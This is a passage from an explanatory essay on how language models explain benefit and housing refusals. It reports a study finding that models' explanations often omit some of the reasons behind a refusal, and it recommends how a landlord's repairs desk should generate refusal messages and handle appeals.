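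*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) measured how often this happens by asking 20 language models to explain refusals from seven rule systems, including the rules for US food aid, public housing and student aid. An explanation passed if changing something it mentioned could reverse the decision. In six of the seven systems, when several rules each justified a refusal, explanations that named only one of them almost never passed.

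When a refusal had several reasons, the five most capable models passed 92% to 99% of the time, and the smallest open models passed 23% to 70% of the time. The best models did worse as the number of reasons grew, averaging 84% when there were at least four. Adding a sentence that asked for every rule behind the refusal raised the pass rates of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking a model to say exactly what the person should change hardly helped.

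The standard for passing was generous, because an explanation could mention the right facts without saying what to do about them. Arunkumar also had 13 models write directly to the applicant. Applying the changes they proposed reversed the refusal in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. The applicants were invented, and language models extracted the advice, so the study doesn't show how real people would act on it.

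Checking whether the explanations were true would not have caught the problem. When AI judges were asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations. When the question was whether following the explanation would work, one judge, GPT-6 Luna, was very good at spotting the failures.

A repairs desk can avoid most of this, because its code can identify which conditions a claim failed. The code should produce the full list, and the model should only put it into plain language. The two adults would then read: "We have booked a visit within three days. An emergency visit requires a room below 16°C and someone at home who is at particular risk from cold. Tell us if either of these changes, or if there is another danger we should know about." If the tenants can't change anything that would affect the decision, the message should make that clear so they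 don't waste effort trying.

Such a message tells a dishonest tenant nothing that the posted rule doesn't.

An appeal has to be decided before the wait it concerns is over. If the adults' visit is due in three days, a decision on day four comes too late, so the landlord should promise one within a working day and keep their place in the line meanwhile. Someone who neither made nor approved the refusal should decide the appeal, and should phone the adults before confirming the refusal.

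A count of successful appeals covers only tenants who appealed. The landlord should also have the same reviewer examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, and reopen any that were wrong without waiting for the tenant to complain.
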